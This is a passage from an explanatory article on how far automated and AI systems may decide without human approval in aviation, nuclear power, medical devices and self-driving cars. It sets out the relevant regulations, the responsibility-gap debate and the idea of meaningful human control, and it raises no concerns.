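A study for EASA, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, examined both plans and concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot in cruise was as safe as flying with two. The problems included fatigue, grogginess after sleep, incapacitation, the loss of cross-checking, and toilet breaks. EASA decided to look first at how more advanced cockpits could help crews of two.

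Both sides have something to gain, since manufacturers want to sell aircraft that cost less to operate and unions want to protect jobs. The study did not prove that the plan would cause more accidents. But two-pilot airliners are extremely safe, and passengers would take on any extra risk while airlines saved money, so it is fair to expect manufacturers to prove that the plan would not cause more accidents. Testing the new equipment with two pilots on board would provide some of that evidence without putting passengers at greater risk.

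### Reactors and medical devices

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets automatic systems shut down a reactor without approval, but it is much stricter about changes to the reactor's power. At conventional plants, only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may use the reactor's controls. By law, anyone who operates other equipment that could affect the power must first have the "knowledge and consent" of the licensed operator at the controls. The difference is sensible because a shutdown nearly always makes the reactor safer, whereas a change in power may not.

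The NRC's AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 describes levels of autonomy from 0, where a plant uses no AI, to 4, where a machine decides without human intervention. At Levels 1 and 2 the machine helps a person decide, and at Level 3 it decides under human supervision. The agency expects to examine uses more closely at higher levels. The NRC uses the levels to plan its work, and they do not authorize any use of AI. Plants have begun with modest uses, such as searching technical documents.

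The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed machine-learning software to make some medical decisions without a clinician. In 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software analyses the pictures without needing a clinician to interpret them. It then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

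In the trial behind the decision, the software detected about 87% of patients who had more than mild damage and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. Roughly a quarter of the patients had such damage, so among 1,000 similar patients the software would miss about 30 and refer about 75 unnecessarily. The misses are less of a concern because many people with diabetes never have the test at all, and a new test a year later could find damage that the first one missed. The FDA could accept these errors because the disease usually progresses slowly and a specialist sees the patient before any treatment.

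The FDA has also authorised devices that treat patients without a person approving each treatment, such as automatic insulin pumps and implanted defibrillators. It judges each device for a specific use, so permission to adjust background insulin does not extend to any other drug. The FDA can approve a plan for changes to a learned model, which lets the manufacturer update the model within agreed limits without a new application. This gives the manufacturer more freedom than EASA's case-by-case control of updates, but it protects patients only if the limits are tight enough.

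US law exempts some software from FDA regulation as a medical device if it advises clinicians who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. EASA similarly suggests that AI tools aviation organisations use in their work may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Both exemptions are reasonable if the check is actually done, but a clinician with two minutes per patient may never review the software's reasoning, even if they could in principle.

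### Who may decide what in December 2026

| Operation | What the system may decide without approval | What people can do | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner with rule-based automation, US and EU | Follow a TCAS order or enforce flight limits, on some types | The pilot in command has final authority and can usually disconnect the system | In force |
| Small aircraft with Autoland, US and EU | Choose an airport and land | An able pilot can cancel it | Certified for emergencies |
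| Learned system at Level 2, EU aviation | Some decisions, if a failure could not be catastrophic | The user can intervene in every decision | Proposed in 2025, with a second proposal needed |
| Learned system at Level 3, EU aviation | Nothing under the proposed rules | A remote person or a machine would oversee it | Draft guidance only |
| Drone beyond the operator's sight, US | Fly its route and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position | A coordinator can intervene, and a supervisor is responsible for safety | Part 108 proposed in 2025; individual permission needed until it takes effect |
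| EHang EH216-S, China | Fly passengers along a route chosen in advance | Ground staff can intervene, but passengers can't fly it | Aircraft certified in 2023, first operators in 2025 |
| Airliner with one pilot at the controls in cruise, US and EU | No authority to replace the second pilot | Two pilots share the flying | Not permitted as a normal way to operate |
| High-risk AI in an electricity network, EU | Decisions that people can effectively oversee | People can override or stop it | Article 14 applies from December 2027 |
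| Conventional nuclear reactor, US | Shut down and start emergency cooling | Licensed operators control changes in power | In force |
| Medical devices, US | Screen for diabetic eye disease, adjust insulin or shock a heart, depending on the device | Clinicians choose the device and treat what it finds | Authorised for each specific use |

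## Who is responsible for a decision that nobody approved?

The pilot in command stays legally responsible for a flight even with no real chance to change what a machine does. David Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, illustrated this problem with an imaginary computer consultant. The user supplies the data, the machine offers a solution, and the user accepts or rejects it. The user is responsible for the outcome, but has little basis for judging the solution and may face serious consequences for wrongly rejecting a good one.

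Woods expected users in this position either to reject everything or never to override the machine. He called this a responsibility/authority double-bind. A doctor who refers a patient to a specialist usually avoids this bind by passing on both the decision and the responsibility for it.

Woods proposed that machines give people evidence to reason with instead of finished solutions. That could help a physician who has a day to decide, but it can't help when a system has to act within seconds. The 737 MAX crews were in a worse position than the user Woods described, because they had to correct software that Boeing had not initially told pilots about.

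### How responsibility creates work

A person who is responsible for a machine's decisions has to watch the machine. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) therefore lists mismatches between responsibility and authority among eight problems that designers should measure when dividing work between people and machines.

Johnson's report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, gives results from simulated descents into Los Angeles in which a simulated pilot and the automation shared the work in four different ways. In the most automated version, the automation managed the descent path, followed the route and received the controller's clearances, but the pilot remained responsible for all three.

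| Division of work | Functions the machine performs but the pilot answers for | Average pilot actions per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 543 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 544 |
| Mixed | 1 | 902 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 773 |

In the two most automated versions, most of the pilot's actions were monitoring, such as confirming a target altitude. The pilot performed fewer actions than in the mostly manual version, but the results varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The mixed version was the busiest because the pilot had to operate some equipment and watch the rest.

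When the researchers limited how many things a simulated pilot could do at once, the pilot stopped monitoring first. A pilot that busy would still be responsible for the machine's decisions but would no longer be checking them. The researchers had programmed the simulated pilot to give monitoring a low priority, so the result follows from a plausible assumption and does not measure how real pilots behave.

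Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam under 25 combinations of authority and responsibility. They used "authority" to mean being assigned to carry out a task, not being able to decide without approval. The total demands on crews and controllers depended more on who was responsible than on who did the work. This result is partly built into the model, which adds a monitoring action whenever one party does something that another must answer for. Still, a company that automates a task but leaves a supervisor responsible for it can't assume that the supervisor now has time to oversee many more drones.

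### Could nobody be to blame?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody has enough control over some machines to deserve the blame for what they do. A person is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. If someone burns down their house with a candle, we blame them, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.

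A machine that keeps learning doesn't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and the building's owner never chose those settings. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

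The argument is weaker for a frozen model, the only kind that EASA's 2024 guidance covers. Its developers can't predict every output, but they can estimate how often it will be wrong. A company that sells a landing system expecting one serious error in 100,000 flights has accepted those errors, even though it can't tell which flights will have them. Matthias similarly allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

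*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The second claim is plausible if we separate blame from the other things people need after an accident. A manufacturer can compensate the injured, give the families an explanation, and fix the system even if it was not careless. If everyone took reasonable care, it may be correct to blame nobody, as it sometimes is when a well-inspected part breaks.

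A different risk is that responsibility becomes so widely shared that nobody acts on it. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026), a study of automation in therapy, describes responsible action as something that people and machines produce together. This may describe accurately how accidents happen, but an injured passenger still needs to know which company to contact, so the law has to name one.

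### Why blame falls on the nearest person

In practice, people often find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several accidents and their news coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

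After the accident at Three Mile Island, a front-page headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators did cut back the cooling, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had tolerated a recurring blockage in the pipes for weeks. American coverage of the 2009 Air France crash also concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that ice could block the aircraft's speed sensors. It had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on the plane that crashed.

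In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone, so some of the blame was fair, but Uber had chosen a design in which one person's attention was the last protection against a known kind of software error.

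Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. The operators couldn't see the fault, and by the time the public heard about it, investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer. People may therefore be most likely to blame the operator in the first days after a dramatic accident, when the operator's actions are the only ones anyone can describe.

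### What would count as meaningful human control?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for what they wanted to preserve, but left it vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it, which they think also apply to cars and other civilian systems.

The first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. Software that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies might score well by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It would fail the tracking condition because it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

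The second is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose programmers know a system's limits but assume that its users will answer for any harm, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Neither group meets both requirements, so nobody is in control.

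Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they earlier chose to drink, and a person can similarly be responsible for a machine's action because they earlier chose to build or use it. Having a person present is not enough if all they can do is press a button when a light comes on. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because they have meaningful control over it.

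The main weakness of the tracking condition is that somebody has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the condition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

### Applying the conditions to an unrequested landing

In December 2025, Autoland took control of a King Air over Colorado although both pilots were conscious and nobody had pressed the button to activate it. The system treats a loss of cabin pressure followed by inaction as a sign of incapacity, but this combination can also occur when the pilots are conscious.

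The disconnect button partly makes up for this. The pilots had their own reasons to want the landing to continue, and the aircraft would have responded if they had changed their minds. But if a truck had been on the runway, Autoland would have landed even though everyone involved had an excellent reason to abandon the landing. Autoland therefore met the tracking condition in the landing that took place, but would have failed it in some others that could easily have happened.

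The tracing condition is easier to meet, because it needs only one suitable person. Garmin's engineers knew what Autoland could do, and the company presumably expected to answer for it. It is less clear that the pilots qualify, since their manual did not say that Autoland could not go around. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this possible.

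If the aircraft had hit a truck, the crew would have been the obvious people to blame under the pilot-in-command rule. Under the tracing condition, much of the responsibility would belong to whoever left the limitation out of the manual. The pilots would have been more responsible if they had known about the limitation and still kept Autoland engaged. An unconscious pilot would not have been responsible for the landing itself, but perhaps would have been partly responsible for an earlier choice, such as flying while ill.

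### How Britain moves responsibility to a company

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a detailed attempt to base legal responsibility on who or what controls the vehicle. It applies in Great Britain and depends on the government authorising particular vehicles as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road to intervene. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for driving at least as safe as that of careful and competent human drivers.

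Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer. This company is responsible for ensuring the car continues to meet the standard. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. The user must still insure the car, keep it roadworthy and stay sober. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

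Suppose an authorised car is driving itself on a motorway and runs into a stationary lorry:

1. The person in the driving seat has not committed a driving offence, even if they were watching a film with the car's permission.
2. Anyone injured can claim from the car's insurer under an earlier Act of 2018, without proving that a driver was careless.
3. The insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer.
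4. Regulators can fine the authorised company, order it to make changes, or suspend the car's authorisation.
5. Government inspectors can investigate the causes, without trying to establish blame.

Under the Act, the company faces regulatory penalties rather than prosecution for careless driving. It also faces criminal charges if it hides or falsifies important safety information. This is sensible, because a careless-driving charge concerns one person's conduct on one journey, whereas a software fault may affect every car of that model.

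The arrangement is weakest when the car signals the user to take over. After a set period, the user loses the immunity and is responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have understood the situation. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, some drivers needed more than 20 seconds to take control. If regulators allowed much shorter periods, the user could be held responsible just when the software had failed. The Act reduces this danger by requiring that the car be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

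The main scheme is not yet in operation. The government has been preparing the safety principles and detailed regulations, and aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme for driverless taxi and bus services, with small pilots planned from spring 2026. Until the government authorises a car as self-driving, the person behind the wheel is still legally the driver.

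### Recording decisions and keeping some for people

Aviation has no comparable law for passenger aircraft. In the September 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Eding Yi proposes grading software's authority and having aircraft record every material decision, including the information the system received, the alternatives it considered and why it chose as it did. Aircraft would also record each handover between an operator and the software. Responsibility would then extend along the whole chain, from the designer who set the system's objectives to the regulator who approved the operation.

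Such records would help protect operators from undeserved blame, because investigators could see what the machine did and what information it gave people. The inputs and the chosen action are easy to store, but the reason for the choice is harder to record. A neural network doesn't contain the reason in readable form, and an explanation generated afterwards may be wrong. Storing the exact version of the model would be more reliable, because engineers could run it again with slightly different inputs. Yi also requires that supervisors have the time and the means to intervene, which a record can't give them.

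Pope Leo XIV took a more restrictive position. He told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and called for institutions to put familiar ethical principles into practice.

The warning about personhood is well founded. If the law treated a landing system as a person, its manufacturer could try to blame the system, which would have no money to compensate anyone. The implications of the Pope's first point depend on what counts as oversight. Implanted defibrillators satisfy it if oversight can mean that doctors choose the settings and review the results. If every decision about life needed prior approval, defibrillators could not be used, and patients would die. The case for requiring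 approval is stronger when a system uses force, because the target has not agreed to the risk and nobody can reverse a death. But approval helps little if the person approving has no independent information, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

### What do people want to keep for themselves?

In a 2024–2025 EASA study, 231 aviation professionals rated eight hypothetical uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance. The average rating was 4.4 out of 7, but two thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. According to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026), they accepted AI for analysis and assistance, but wanted clear rules on responsibility and the ability to intervene when AI makes important decisions.

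A larger survey of the public was due in 2026, and EASA does not appear to have published its results. money.ro lists five scenarios:

- a drone that lands itself safely
- management of air traffic before flights take off
- early detection of faults in aircraft
- aircraft that taxi by themselves
- planning of gates and delays at airports

EASA wants to know whether people would let AI decide in these cases or only recommend, and whether they think an operator must always be able to step in. It has said that the answers will not determine whether a system gets approval, which is right because public confidence doesn't make a system safe.

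Most of these scenarios leave plenty of time to ask a person, so the answers will reveal little about emergencies. Someone who wants a human to approve every important decision may be picturing an alert pilot. EASA would have to ask them about an unconscious pilot to find out what they want in that case.
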